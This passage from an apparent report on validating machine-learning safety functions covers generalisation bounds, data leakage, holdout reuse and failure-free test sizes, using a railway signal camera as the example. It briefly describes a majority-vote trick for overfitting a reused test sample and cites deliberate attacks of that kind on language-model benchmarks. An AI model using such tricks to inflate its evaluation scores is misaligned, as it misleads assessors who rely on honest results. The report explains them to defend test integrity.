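The classical bound doesn't explain why many networks with far more parameters than training examples predict well. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on photographs with random labels. The networks fitted those labels perfectly, although the same kind of network predicts well when the labels are true. A family of formulas that can fit any labels on the whole training sample has a VC dimension at least as large as that sample, which makes the bound useless. With a VC dimension of three million for the small network, 50,000 examples and a C₁ of 1, the bound guarantees only that the error rate is below about 775%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, which *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) defines as an upper limit larger than the greatest possible error.

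Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older theory already explains the good predictions. Wilson's example is a polynomial, a sum of powers of x, with terms up to the 150th power and a penalty that rises with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, the high powers cost too much and the fit is a straight line, yet the same polynomial can bend through every point of pure noise. The number of parameters is then a poor measure of complexity, because the formula is flexible but prefers simple solutions. The matching bound uses the size C of the trained network's compressed file, in bits:

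R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A network with millions of parameters can have a small C if its parameters follow a pattern. Wilson cites a similar bound for such a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Under that bound, the network's error is below 16.6% with at least 95% probability.

This is an impressive theoretical result, but a railway cannot use a signal reader that may be wrong one time in six. The error bound also still shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. Even if the network made no training errors and its compressed size stayed the same, getting from 16.6% down to 1 in 10,000 would take about 2.8 million times as many examples.

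Other theorists regard the question as less settled. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) agree that networks seem to have a built-in preference for simple functions, but write that researchers still have to work out how it arises. They expect the answer to depend on special properties of networks and of natural data. Wilson also calls it an open question why larger networks have a stronger preference for simplicity.

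A formula with millions of parameters does not always need many more millions of examples, although people often argue for large samples by claiming that it does. Nobody has a better rule that gives a usable number for safety, so developers find out whether they had enough examples by testing the trained system. A preference for simple rules also helps little with rare cases and may even do harm, since the simplest rule that fits thousands of clean signals may be wrong for a signal covered in snow.

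### Pre-trained models

Developers can also start from a model that someone else has trained on a huge general collection, often without labels. During this pre-training, the model might learn about edges, textures and shapes by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The developers then adapt it to their own task with a much smaller labelled sample.

Recent measurements of the saving come from medical imaging. *VoxForge* (2026) describes a pre-trained model that outlines anatomical structures in body scans. With 29 labelled CT scans, it did about as well as SPECTRE, a rival pre-trained model, with all 293. VoxForge scored 0.9 points higher on a 100-point measure of overlap (Dice), with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 2.2, even though SPECTRE had seen images from the same dataset during its own pre-training. Both models were pre-trained, so this tenfold saving does not show how many labels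 pre-training itself saves.

Tests that give one model different amounts of labelled data are more direct, and their results vary by task. In *Towards Generalist Intelligence in Dentistry* (2025), a pre-trained model with a quarter of the labels performed nearly as well as it did with all of them on several tasks, including outlining the lower jaw. But in *A generalizable structural brain MRI foundation model via dual-priority federated pretraining* (2026), cutting the labelled data from half to a quarter lowered the average overlap from 68.3% to 61.5%. These are also average scores. The 34 test scans in the VoxForge comparison were too few to measure errors that occur once in 10,000 cases.

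Most of the examples that developers no longer collect are now in the pre-training sample. *DINO-YOLO* (2025) describes a detector for street scenes that learned from 5,233 labelled training images, but part of the detector came from a model pre-trained on 1.7 billion general images, about 325,000 for every labelled one. The general images needed no labels, which saved work, but the finished system's behaviour depends on them too. In Schäbe and Shubinsky's terms, they belong to the third element of the product. Developers of a signal reader who download such a model are unlikely to know what most of the images show.

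Pre-training can help even when its data lacks the exact subject. *Sample‐Efficient Transfer Learning for Histopathological Detection of HNSCC* reports that a medical model recognised head and neck cancer in tissue samples competitively after training on a limited number of labelled cases, although its pre-training had included no such tissue. A signal reader might similarly benefit from pre-training on photographs with plenty of snow and no railway signals. But the review *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* warns that a model that transfers efficiently can transfer a bias from one make of scanner "just as efficiently".

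Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, recommend that developers track the versions of open-source pre-trained models and their data as strictly as those of their own models and data. They work on autonomous flight, where keeping such records is normal. A version number identifies the model, but to find out whether the pre-training images included signals in fog, an assessor needs access to the images or at least a good description of them.

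### Must the training sample match reality?

Developers often make rare cases far more common in the training sample than they will be in operation. This makes the sample unrepresentative of the operating domain and changes what the system learns.

If the colour-score camera's training sample has equal numbers of reds and greens, the cut-off with the fewest mistakes is halfway, at 5. If the developers train with 99 reds for every green, the cut-off moves to about 6.8. The share of reds classified as green then falls from 0.6% to 0.03%, but nearly 6% of greens are classified as red. Training on the skewed sample has the same effect as weighting a missed red 99 times as heavily as a missed green. That can be a sensible choice for a safety function, so real proportions are not always the best ones to train on.

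Engineers disagree about whether the training sample must be representative. Delseny and colleagues discuss requiring this only of the validation sample, since representativeness is so hard to assess and the validation sample is the one that demonstrates compliance. They leave the question open, describing the idea as "still very controversial" within their group, and give two objections. Developers might discover late that their training sample was weak, which raises costs, and dropping the requirement removes one level of checking, which raises the risk. Delseny and colleagues also count the training data as part of the system's specification, so gaps in the data are gaps in the specification.

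Durand and colleagues take the stricter view that the training, tuning and validation samples should all represent the operating domain identically. Yet they argue that certification could rest on the finished model and the validation sample alone, and that keeping full records of the training data is good practice but perhaps less critical. If an assessor can do without those records, it is hard to see why the proportions in the training sample must match those in the operating domain.

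Both objections in the white paper are convincing when the training sample lacks a condition entirely, but much weaker when only the proportions are wrong. A training sample without any snow is likely to produce a camera that fails in snow, and it's better to find that out before the final test. A sample with fifty times too much snow doesn't have that problem. It does break the learning-theory bounds' assumption that training examples come from the same source as future cases, but those bounds are too loose to support a safety case anyway. Coverage therefore matters more than correct proportions in the training sample, provided that the developers record what they oversampled and check how it affected the ordinary cases.

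## Why a second, independent sample is needed

Developers can't judge the trained camera on its own training sample, because its score there depends both on how well it has learned to read signals and on how closely it fits the chance features of that sample.

### Errors on learned and untouched examples

A problem with a single parameter shows the effect exactly. Suppose a developer predicts a quantity by averaging n earlier measurements, which scatter around the true value with variance σ². The mean squared error of that prediction is

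σ² × (1 − 1/n) on the n measurements that went into the average

σ² × (1 + 1/n) on a new measurement

With ten measurements and one fitted parameter, the error is 0.9σ² on the old measurements and 1.1σ² on new ones. For a linear formula with k parameters fitted to n measurements, the two errors are (1 − k/n)σ² and (1 + k/n)σ², if the new measurements use the same inputs. When k reaches n, the error is zero on the old measurements and 2σ² on new ones.

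The gap can be much larger for networks. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained eight small networks to recognise digits drawn as simple curves. The weakest got 54% of untouched examples right. When they trained it directly on the test examples, it got 100% of those right.

Now suppose the camera is finished, and someone draws n new encounters with red signals at random from its operating domain. None of these encounters influenced the camera, so it misreads each one with the same probability p, whatever happens on the others. The number of misread signals then follows the binomial law:

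P(k misread) = n! / (k!(n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For k = 0 this is (1 − p)ⁿ. A camera that fails on 1% of signals has a probability of 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%, of reading 299 signals without a mistake. An assessor who sees all 299 signals read correctly can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%.

The binomial law holds for any camera, whether it has four parameters or three million. Condurache's formula gives 6.7 billion as the number of training examples needed to show the same 1% for the small network, because it covers every version that training might have picked. An untouched sample tests only one version, so the number of candidates in the formula is 1 and the result is 300 examples.

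### Why two samples become three

Developers rarely train just one version. Suppose they train twenty, each of which fails 1% of the time, and run them all on the same 299 cases. Each has a 5% chance of a perfect score. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is

1 − (1 − 0.0495)²⁰ = 0.64

The developers would probably choose that version and report 299 correct readings out of 299, although it is no better than the other nineteen. Versions trained on the same pictures tend to misread the same signals, so in practice the chance that at least one of the twenty reads all 299 correctly is somewhere between 5% and 64%.

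Choosing between versions is thus a form of training, with the version number as one more parameter. *Machine Learning Model Validation*, from the verification project VALU3S, notes that the sample used for such choices biases the model, because developers tailor the model to it. Developers therefore make these choices on a tuning sample and keep a third sample for the final test. In the example, the lucky version would then be tested on 299 new cases and fail at least one with 95% probability.

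Setting a cut-off also means choosing between versions of the system. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) warns against calibrating thresholds on test data, and this applies to the camera's colour-score cut-off. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) work with a laser-based car detector that rejects its own uncertain detections. In an earlier paper, they selected the rejection thresholds on all their frames, which left no separate data to test them. In the 2026 paper, they use separate data for setting the candidate thresholds, selecting one and testing it.

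Developers can also do without the third sample if they know the number of candidates beforehand and make the test stricter. To keep the total chance of a lucky pass at 5% with twenty candidates, each may have a chance of only 0.25%, which takes 597 cases instead of 299. A thousand candidates would take 986. The number of cases rises slowly, but the calculation holds only if the developers settle on all the candidates before they see any results.

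### Using the validation sample again

When a camera fails its final test, the developers look at the result, change something and submit a new version. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) why a second test on the same sample is less reliable. The new version depends on the earlier result, which depends on the sample, so the new version is no longer independent of the sample, even if the developers never saw any of its pictures.

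The damage depends on how much the developers learn from each attempt. If the assessor tells them only "pass" or "fail", and they stop at the first pass, someone could in principle write down in advance what they would submit after one failure, after two, and so on. Twenty attempts then count as twenty fixed candidates, and 597 cases are still enough.

A more detailed reply increases the number of possible versions the developers can end up with. Dwork and colleagues show that if all the replies together contain b bits of information, this number is at most 2^b. For a limit of 1%, each extra bit therefore requires about 69 more cases. A score with 256 possible values contains eight bits, so each such reply requires about 550 more. These figures are for the worst case, and ordinary developers may do much less harm.

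A known trick shows the worst case of reusing a validation sample. A cheat submits 1,000 lists of random guesses for 10,000 signals, of which half are red and half are green. Each list scores close to 50%. The cheat flips every guess in the lists that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 1,000 lists on each signal. The vote will score about 60% on those 10,000 signals and about 50% on any others.

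Assessors can use a fresh sample for every attempt, which stops the results of one test from shaping the answers to the next. Repeated attempts still raise the chance of a lucky pass. If twenty cameras each fail 1% of the time and are tested on twenty different samples of 299 cases, there is still a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck. The assessor therefore has to count the attempts and make the test stricter as they increase. Each fresh sample also needs new filming and labelling.

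Another remedy is to keep part of the data hidden. Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, scores entries on a public sample while a competition is open and ranks the entrants on a private one, as *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest to detect the Higgs boson, with almost 2,000 participants. One team led the public ranking after adjusting its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, but finished eighth on the private sample.

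Dwork and colleagues proposed a third remedy, the reusable holdout, in which developers can query the validation sample only through an algorithm. For each version, the algorithm compares the average scores on the training and validation samples. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ, it returns the validation score with random noise added. For a validation sample of n independent cases, the number of queries the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of times it detects overfitting grows no faster than n².

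The reusable holdout is better suited to comparing ordinary accuracy than to proving that failures are rare. Its guarantee limits the absolute error of the score, and showing a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 requires an absolute error smaller than that. By Hoeffding's inequality, answering even one question this accurately would take about 150 million cases, while a single test with no failures would need only 30,000. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) describes a simpler related method, which publishes a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. The rankings hardly changed when Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real Kaggle submissions. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that lets entrants overfit severely when the sample is small, and a safety function may have only a few recordings of its rare conditions.

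### What independence means

Write f for the finished system, with its cut-offs and everything else the developers chose, and S for the validation sample. The two are independent if

P(S = s | f) = P(S = s) for every possible sample s

This means that someone who knew everything about the camera could not predict the validation sample any better than someone who knew only the operating domain. Both samples may still include red signals in the rain, because rain is part of the domain. The binomial law also requires the cases within S to be independent of one another, which affects how many of them count.

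People who ask for independent samples may mean that the samples should share no items, that they should share no sources, or that a separate team should do the testing.

Items shared by the training and test samples are the easiest kind of overlap to find. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 datasets of measurements over time. In 17 of them, at least one test series was identical to a training series. In one dataset on power consumption, 67 of the 180 test series (37%) had such a match. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports the clearest kind of overlap in about 1.5% of ImageNet's test images.

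If a share L of the validation sample is leaked, then at worst the system gets all of those cases right, and the measured failure rate is (1 − L) times the rate on the untouched cases. When L is 1.5%, the difference hardly matters. When L is 37%, only 188 of the 299 cases are real tests, and the camera that fails 1% of the time passes with a probability of 15% instead of 5%.

Two samples can come from the same source without having any item in common. A train travelling at 100 kilometres an hour moves about a metre between frames of a video recorded at 25 frames a second. If a developer puts a random fifth of the frames into the validation sample and the rest into the training sample, 96% of the validation frames have an immediate neighbour in the training sample. No frame is in both samples, but neighbouring frames show practically the same view of the same signal in the same light.

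Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, use the same example to explain the independence property in ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. They say that splitting sequential video frames between training and test data violates this property, as does taking all the data from the same streets, weather and traffic. They also cite work on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets whose training and test drives often visit the same places. Map-drawing systems did significantly worse when researchers made sure that the training and test places didn't overlap.

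*The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compares three ways of splitting video for a network that separates the colour of surfaces from the light falling on them. The network scored 17.65 decibels on surface colour with randomly split frames, where higher is better. It scored 17.28 when trained on the earlier part of each scene and tested on the later part, and 16.16 when whole scenes were held back. The squared error was about 40% larger with whole scenes held back than with randomly split frames. Splitting by time removed only a quarter of the inflation in the random-split score, because the characters, materials and lighting stay the same throughout a scene.

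Software can find many of these related images. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of discarded data-centre hardware, gives each image a 64-bit fingerprint of its appearance and groups images whose fingerprints differ from that of a central image by at most six bits. With a random split, 75% of the test images would have had a near-duplicate in the training set. *E-Waste-Bench* instead keeps each group on one side of the split, which reduces that figure to zero. But fingerprints are unlikely to match two recordings of the same signal in different weather, so developers also need records of where and when each picture was taken.

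The developers' intended claim determines which sources must differ between the two samples. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* distinguishes two tasks. If the task is to recognise a class in new people, no person may be in both samples. If it is to recognise a known person, the test must use new recordings of that person. In 24 UCR datasets, the split breaks the rule for its task. If the railway wants to use the camera on new lines, the validation sample needs signals that are not in the training sample. The same signals may appear in both samples, but on different days, if the camera will only ever work on the lines where it was trained.

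A separate team is neither necessary nor sufficient for statistical independence. A single engineer can get an unbiased result by locking away randomly chosen recordings before development begins and opening them only once, whereas outside testers who use the developers' own recordings get a biased one. Separation is useful in practice because it limits the developers' access to the test data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, observe that leakage often occurs because researchers can see the whole dataset while they build the model. In competitions, an impartial third party holds the test data, and regulators have their own rules about who may hold it.

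### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews, covering 17 scientific fields, that had found errors in machine-learning studies. Leakage occurred in every field, and the errors affected 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. In one review of legal studies, 156 of 171 papers had problems. These numbers don't measure how common leakage is overall, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their count as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

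They also checked studies that predict civil wars. Complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a simple and much older method. Every paper that claimed this had leakage, and when they corrected it, the complex models were no longer substantively better.

Some of the eight types of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan list would be easy to commit with the signal camera. Developers who want more snow in training may copy each snowy picture ten times. If they do this before they divide the data, copies end up in both samples. They may also discard pictures in which people could not agree on the signal. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study of autism that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so its results were probably too good. Arp and colleagues use the term "selective snooping" for removing cases based on information that would not be available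 in practice. They found at least three of their ten pitfalls in each of 30 papers from leading computer-security conferences, and advise researchers to split off the test data early and store it separately.

### "Completely diverse", and cases that exist only once

Schäbe and Shubinsky want a second sample that is both "completely diverse" and representative. This makes sense if "diverse" refers to the sources. The second sample should then contain different journeys, days and, where the claim requires it, different signals, drawn from the same domain as the first. Taken literally, "completely diverse" would mean that the validation sample contained only conditions missing from training, and the two samples could not then both represent the same operating domain. "Diverse" also cannot mean different proportions, which gave Wiesbrock's two testers different accuracies for the same program.

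Splitting data by source makes it harder to divide rare cases between samples. The makers of a capsule endoscopy dataset, recorded by tiny cameras that patients swallow, kept all the frames from each video in the same sample. According to *Local Lesion Generation is Effective for Capsule Endoscopy Image Data Augmentation* (2024), this worsened the imbalance between common and rare findings because the findings were unevenly spread across the videos.

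The single recording of a red signal half hidden by snow is the extreme case. Dividing its frames between the training and validation samples would be leakage. If the developers keep the recording for validation and the camera reads it correctly, they learn very little, since a camera that misreads half of all such signals would pass the same test half the time. At 95% confidence, one success rules out only failure rates above 95%. A failure would be far more informative, because it would be very unlikely if the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000.

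They could also test a version trained without the recording and then retrain with it, but then they would install a version they had not tested. It is usually better to train on the recording and state that the validation sample contains no evidence about half-covered signals. The assessor can then exclude that condition from the operating domain or ask for more recordings.

### Old systems on new samples

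Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested what happens when researchers have used the same test sample for almost ten years. They built a new ImageNet sample of 10,000 images, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. They also built a new sample of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, then ran existing models on both new samples.

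Recht and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on new test images for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on new ones for CIFAR-10. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point at most. They split the rest into an adaptivity gap, caused by tuning to the old sample, and a distribution gap, caused by differences between the two sets of images. The newest models lost the least accuracy even though they came after the most tuning, and the ranking of models hardly changed, which is evidence against tuning as the main cause. When the researchers kept only the easiest new images, accuracy returned almost exactly to the old levels, and they concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

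For a safety claim, the error rate is more revealing than the accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.9 points, but its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, nearly three times as high. For ImageNet, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to their results can be rewritten as

new error = 9.2% + 1.11 × old error

If the line held that far, a model with no errors on the old sample would still have had an error rate of about 9% on the new one. The new sample was independent of the models, and its makers had tried hard to match the old one, but small differences in how people chose the pictures had a larger effect than everything else. Such differences would matter far more in a test against a safety limit of 1 in 10,000.

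Kapoor and Narayanan cite a similar problem in medicine. Zech and colleagues found that models trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from one hospital did not generalise to another, because the hospitals produce their images in subtly different ways. A held-back sample of new patients from the first hospital would have been independent of the model and given a correct result for that hospital, but it would not have supported a claim about hospitals in general.

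### How much harm reuse does in practice

Recht and colleagues' results suggest that years of tuning to the same images did little damage, and other evidence supports this. According to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions compared scores on the public and sealed samples and found little sign of substantial overfitting. The paper itself reports that in about 60% of tuning runs the search did no harm of this kind.

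In the most direct experiment, Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 model versions across 40 combinations of model and task, with images and with text. In each run they trained thirty versions and picked the best one twice, once by score on a tuning sample and once by score on the test sample. Picking on the test sample raised the average reported accuracy in all 40 combinations, by 0.08 to 2.81 percentage points. When every model was picked this way, the ranking stayed the same on three of the five tasks, and on the other two a single pair of nearly equal models changed places. For CIFAR-10 they also tested the chosen versions on Recht and colleagues' new images, where the advantage from picking on the test sample disappeared.

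The mild results have several explanations. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers mostly react to clear improvements on the best previous score, so they use little of the information in the scores. Arora and Zhang's *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) proposes estimating overfitting from the length of the description an expert would need to rebuild the model. The expert is assumed to know the field but to have seen nothing that could have leaked from the test sample. A model with a short description cannot contain much information about particular test cases. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that do machine-learning research.

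Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the first explanation can fail when a benchmark reports many separate scores. With a single score, the sample needed to track the best of k submissions grows only with the logarithm of k. The required sample can grow with the square root of k when there are many scores, because different submissions can be best in different respects and each new best reveals something. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with a version of the majority-vote trick. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, it took an undeserved first place on the reused sample in 49% of trials on average. When it saw results for separate tasks, it did so in 95%. These were deliberate attacks, and the paper leaves open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. A railway that gives developers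 separate results for snow, fog and night should consider this risk.

The reassuring findings are mostly about rankings, and a ranking stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. An assessor has to compare one system's score with a fixed limit, so the size of the rise matters. Fregonara and colleagues also tried only thirty randomly chosen settings per run, and they warn that a search that uses its earlier results to choose new settings could inflate scores more.

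Chance also has a much larger relative effect on test results when failures are rare. A model with a 5% error rate makes about 500 errors on 10,000 pictures, with a standard deviation of 22. The best result among thirty equally good versions might be 455 errors, 9% fewer than expected. In a safety test of 299 cases, a camera that fails 1% of the time makes three errors on average. If thirty such versions had independent results, there would be a 78% chance that at least one made no errors. A perfect score on a reused sample is therefore weak evidence that dangerous failures are rare, even though reusing a sample may be harmless for comparing image classifiers.

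## How large the validation sample must be

The formula that gives the 299 signals needed to show a failure probability below 1% works for any limit. At the limits used in safety engineering, the required samples are very large.

### Tests without failures

Write α for the limit on the failure probability, and δ for the chance that a camera no better than the limit passes by luck. A camera exactly at the limit reads n independent signals correctly with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, and a worse camera does so less often. The assessor therefore needs

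(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − α) ≤ ln δ. Since ln(1 − α) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

This is the zero-failure bound. When the limit α is small, ln(1 − α) is almost exactly −α, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so at 95% confidence n is about 3/α, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The table gives the number of independent cases for 95% confidence, depending on how many failures occur among them.

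| Limit on the failure probability | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |

A limit ten times lower takes ten times as many cases. Someone who checked one signal per second, day and night, would need 95 years to check 3 billion. Raising the confidence adds far fewer cases, because the number of cases depends on δ only through its logarithm. Going from 95% to 99% confidence at a limit of 1 in 100 raises the number from 299 to 459.

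### Failures during the test, and good cameras that fail it

The columns for one and two failures come from the binomial law. If the assessor allows one failure, a camera at the limit can pass with no failures or with exactly one, and the two chances together must not exceed δ:

(1 − α)ⁿ + nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ δ

The first failure therefore makes the test about 58% longer, and a second makes it about 2.1 times as long as the original.

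The assessor has to decide beforehand how many failures to allow. Suppose the developers plan 299 cases, extend the test to 473 after one failure, and to 628 after a second. A camera that fails 1% of the time has three chances to pass, so it passes about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

A test that allows no mistakes also rejects many good cameras. If the limit is a 1% error rate, a camera with a 0.5% error rate is twice as good as required, yet it has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake on 299 signals. A camera with a 0.1% error rate still fails the test 26% of the time. If the developers instead test that camera on 628 signals and allow up to two mistakes, it passes 97% of the time.

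Wiesbrock gives a formula that limits both errors, failing a good system and passing a bad one. It assumes that the true failure probability p is about half the limit p₀:

n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

The accepted chances of the two errors set the two z's, and each z is 1.645 for a chance of 5%. For a limit of 1 in 100, the formula gives about 3,130 cases, of which the camera may misread roughly 22. That is more than ten times the 299 cases of the zero-failure test. The closer the camera's error rate is to the limit, the more cases the test needs. A camera with an error rate only 10% below a 1% limit would need about 102,000. Developers can therefore greatly reduce testing by building a camera that is far more accurate than the limit requires.

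### Ten times or a hundred times the data

The learning-theory bounds for training samples usually require a hundred times as many examples for a tenfold gain in precision, and some test plans use a bound of the same kind. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, applies one to an aircraft braking system that looks for "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. Pai wants to know the share of images in which the detector misses a sign to within ε = 0.012, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error:

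n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

This gives 26,393 independent samples. With ε at 0.0012 it would give 2.6 million.

Pai's formula requires more cases than the zero-failure bound because it is valid for any failure probability, including 50%, where the observed failure rate varies most. In n cases, the observed rate typically deviates from the true probability p by √(p(1 − p)/n). If p is around one half, reducing this deviation to ε requires a number of cases proportional to 1/ε². If p is as small as the limit α, the deviation is only about √(α/n), and reducing it to a fixed fraction of α requires a number proportional to 1/α. An assessor who sees thousands of cases without a failure has evidence that p is small, and can use the zero-failure bound.

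Pai calls the figure of 26,393 a pessimistic worst case and mentions the normal approximation as an alternative. With a miss rate of about 10%, that approximation gives roughly 6,800.

### Failure-free hours

For a function that runs all the time, safety engineers count operating hours instead of cases. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, so T must be at least about 3/λ.

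Besides the 300 million failure-free hours for SIL 4, Braband and Schäbe quote 3 million for SIL 1. For continuous operation, IEC 61508 sets SIL 1 at 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and SIL 4 at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹. By the rule of three, SIL 1 therefore requires between 300,000 and 3 million failure-free hours, and SIL 4 between 300 million and 3 billion. Braband and Schäbe's figures use the strict end of the band for SIL 1 but the lenient end for SIL 4. For functions that act on demand, they use the lenient end for both levels. If they did the same for continuous operation, SIL 1 would require 300,000 hours, and SIL 4 would require a thousand times as many hours as SIL 1 instead of a hundred times as many.

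A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 14 hours a day, accumulates about 5 million operating hours a year. It would reach 300,000 hours in three weeks and 300 million in 59 years. If each train meets a signal every three minutes, the fleet would meet 6 billion signals in those 300 million hours. The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays constant, which is unlikely if the developers update the software or the operating conditions change.

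### Obstacle detection on freight trains

Some railway researchers hope to meet such limits by combining several weaker detectors. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) study obstacle detection for freight trains that run without staff on board. They assign the function SIL 3, which requires fewer than 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour. Showing this directly would take 30 million failure-free hours. Their design has three subsystems with two channels each, and it falls back to a safe state unless all three subsystems agree. They conclude that this design can meet the limit for trains travelling at up to 120 kilometres an hour, even with cameras as the only sensors.

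If each subsystem misses one obstacle in 1,000, and the misses are independent, all three miss the same obstacle once in a billion cases. Testers could then check each subsystem on 2,995 obstacles instead of checking the whole system on 3 billion. But the smaller sample is enough only if the misses are independent. If one miss in ten is due to fog that blinds all the cameras, the system misses about one obstacle in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the rate calculated under independence. Testing each subsystem on its own would not reveal this higher rate.

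Peleska and colleagues also need an error probability for each trained network. Their method analyses the network's layers to divide the possible images into classes. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) treats the test as a coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys packets at random until they own every card in a set. Here the testers draw obstacle images at random from a large database and record the class of each. If many images fit no class, the developers retrain the network with more examples and the testers start again.

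With 100 equally common classes, the testers would need about 519 draws on average to see them all. A class that makes up one image in 10,000 takes 10,000 draws on average to appear. The testers may also never have seen some type of obstacle. A type with probability p is missing from n independent draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the zero-failure formula again. Ruling out every unseen type with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or more takes 29,956 draws, however well the testers have formed the other classes. For an error probability of one in a trillion, the rule of three gives 3 trillion samples, while Gleirscher and colleagues cite another work's estimate of about 10 trillion.

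### Driverless miles

Kalra and Paddock asked in 2016 how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American traffic then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. With one fatal crash it would need 435 million miles, and with two it would need 578 million. If the fleet's true rate were 20% lower, showing that it is safer would take about 22 billion miles by Wiesbrock's formula, with a 5% chance of each type of error.

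Driverless fleets have now reached the shortest of these distances. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June. In October, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the total at over 300 million autonomous miles, according to a Chinese news brief, 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

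The bound depends on the number of failures as well as the distance driven. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. This implies that its cars had about 185 such crashes, enough to estimate the injury rate to within about 15%. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Deaths are much rarer, so their rate is still much less certain. Waymo changed its software over this distance, so the data cover a series of related systems.

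A smaller fleet can show much less. Tesla announced 10 million robotaxi miles in December 2026, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether these included supervised driving. Even if all the miles were driverless and free of fatal crashes, they would only show a rate below 30 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit about 27 times the human rate used above.

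### What counts as one case

All these numbers refer to independent cases, but 299 frames of video may show only three signals. Suppose a camera misreads 1% of signals, and reads each signal either correctly in every frame or wrongly in every frame. It then has a 97% chance of reading all 299 frames correctly, so it would almost always pass a test that it should pass only 5% of the time.

Pai's braking system shows how strongly dependence between images can affect a calculated failure rate. The system looks at twelve images in a row and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six. If the detector misses the sign in 10% of images, independently each time, the system misses only 5 signs in 100,000, which is within the limit of 20 in 100,000. But if all twelve images fail together, for example because of glare, the system misses one sign in ten, which is 2,000 times as many. Pai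 acknowledges that consecutive camera images are not independent, and therefore uses the calculation only to set requirements and says that engineers must verify the system on real image sequences.

Patel and Jung measured how much the choice of unit matters in two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. Their laser-based (LiDAR) car detector consists of four networks trained from different random starting points, and it reports a car only if at least three of them detect it. Patel and Jung used two measures of uncertainty to decide which detections to reject: how much the networks' estimates of the car's position and size differ, and how low their confidence is that the car exists.

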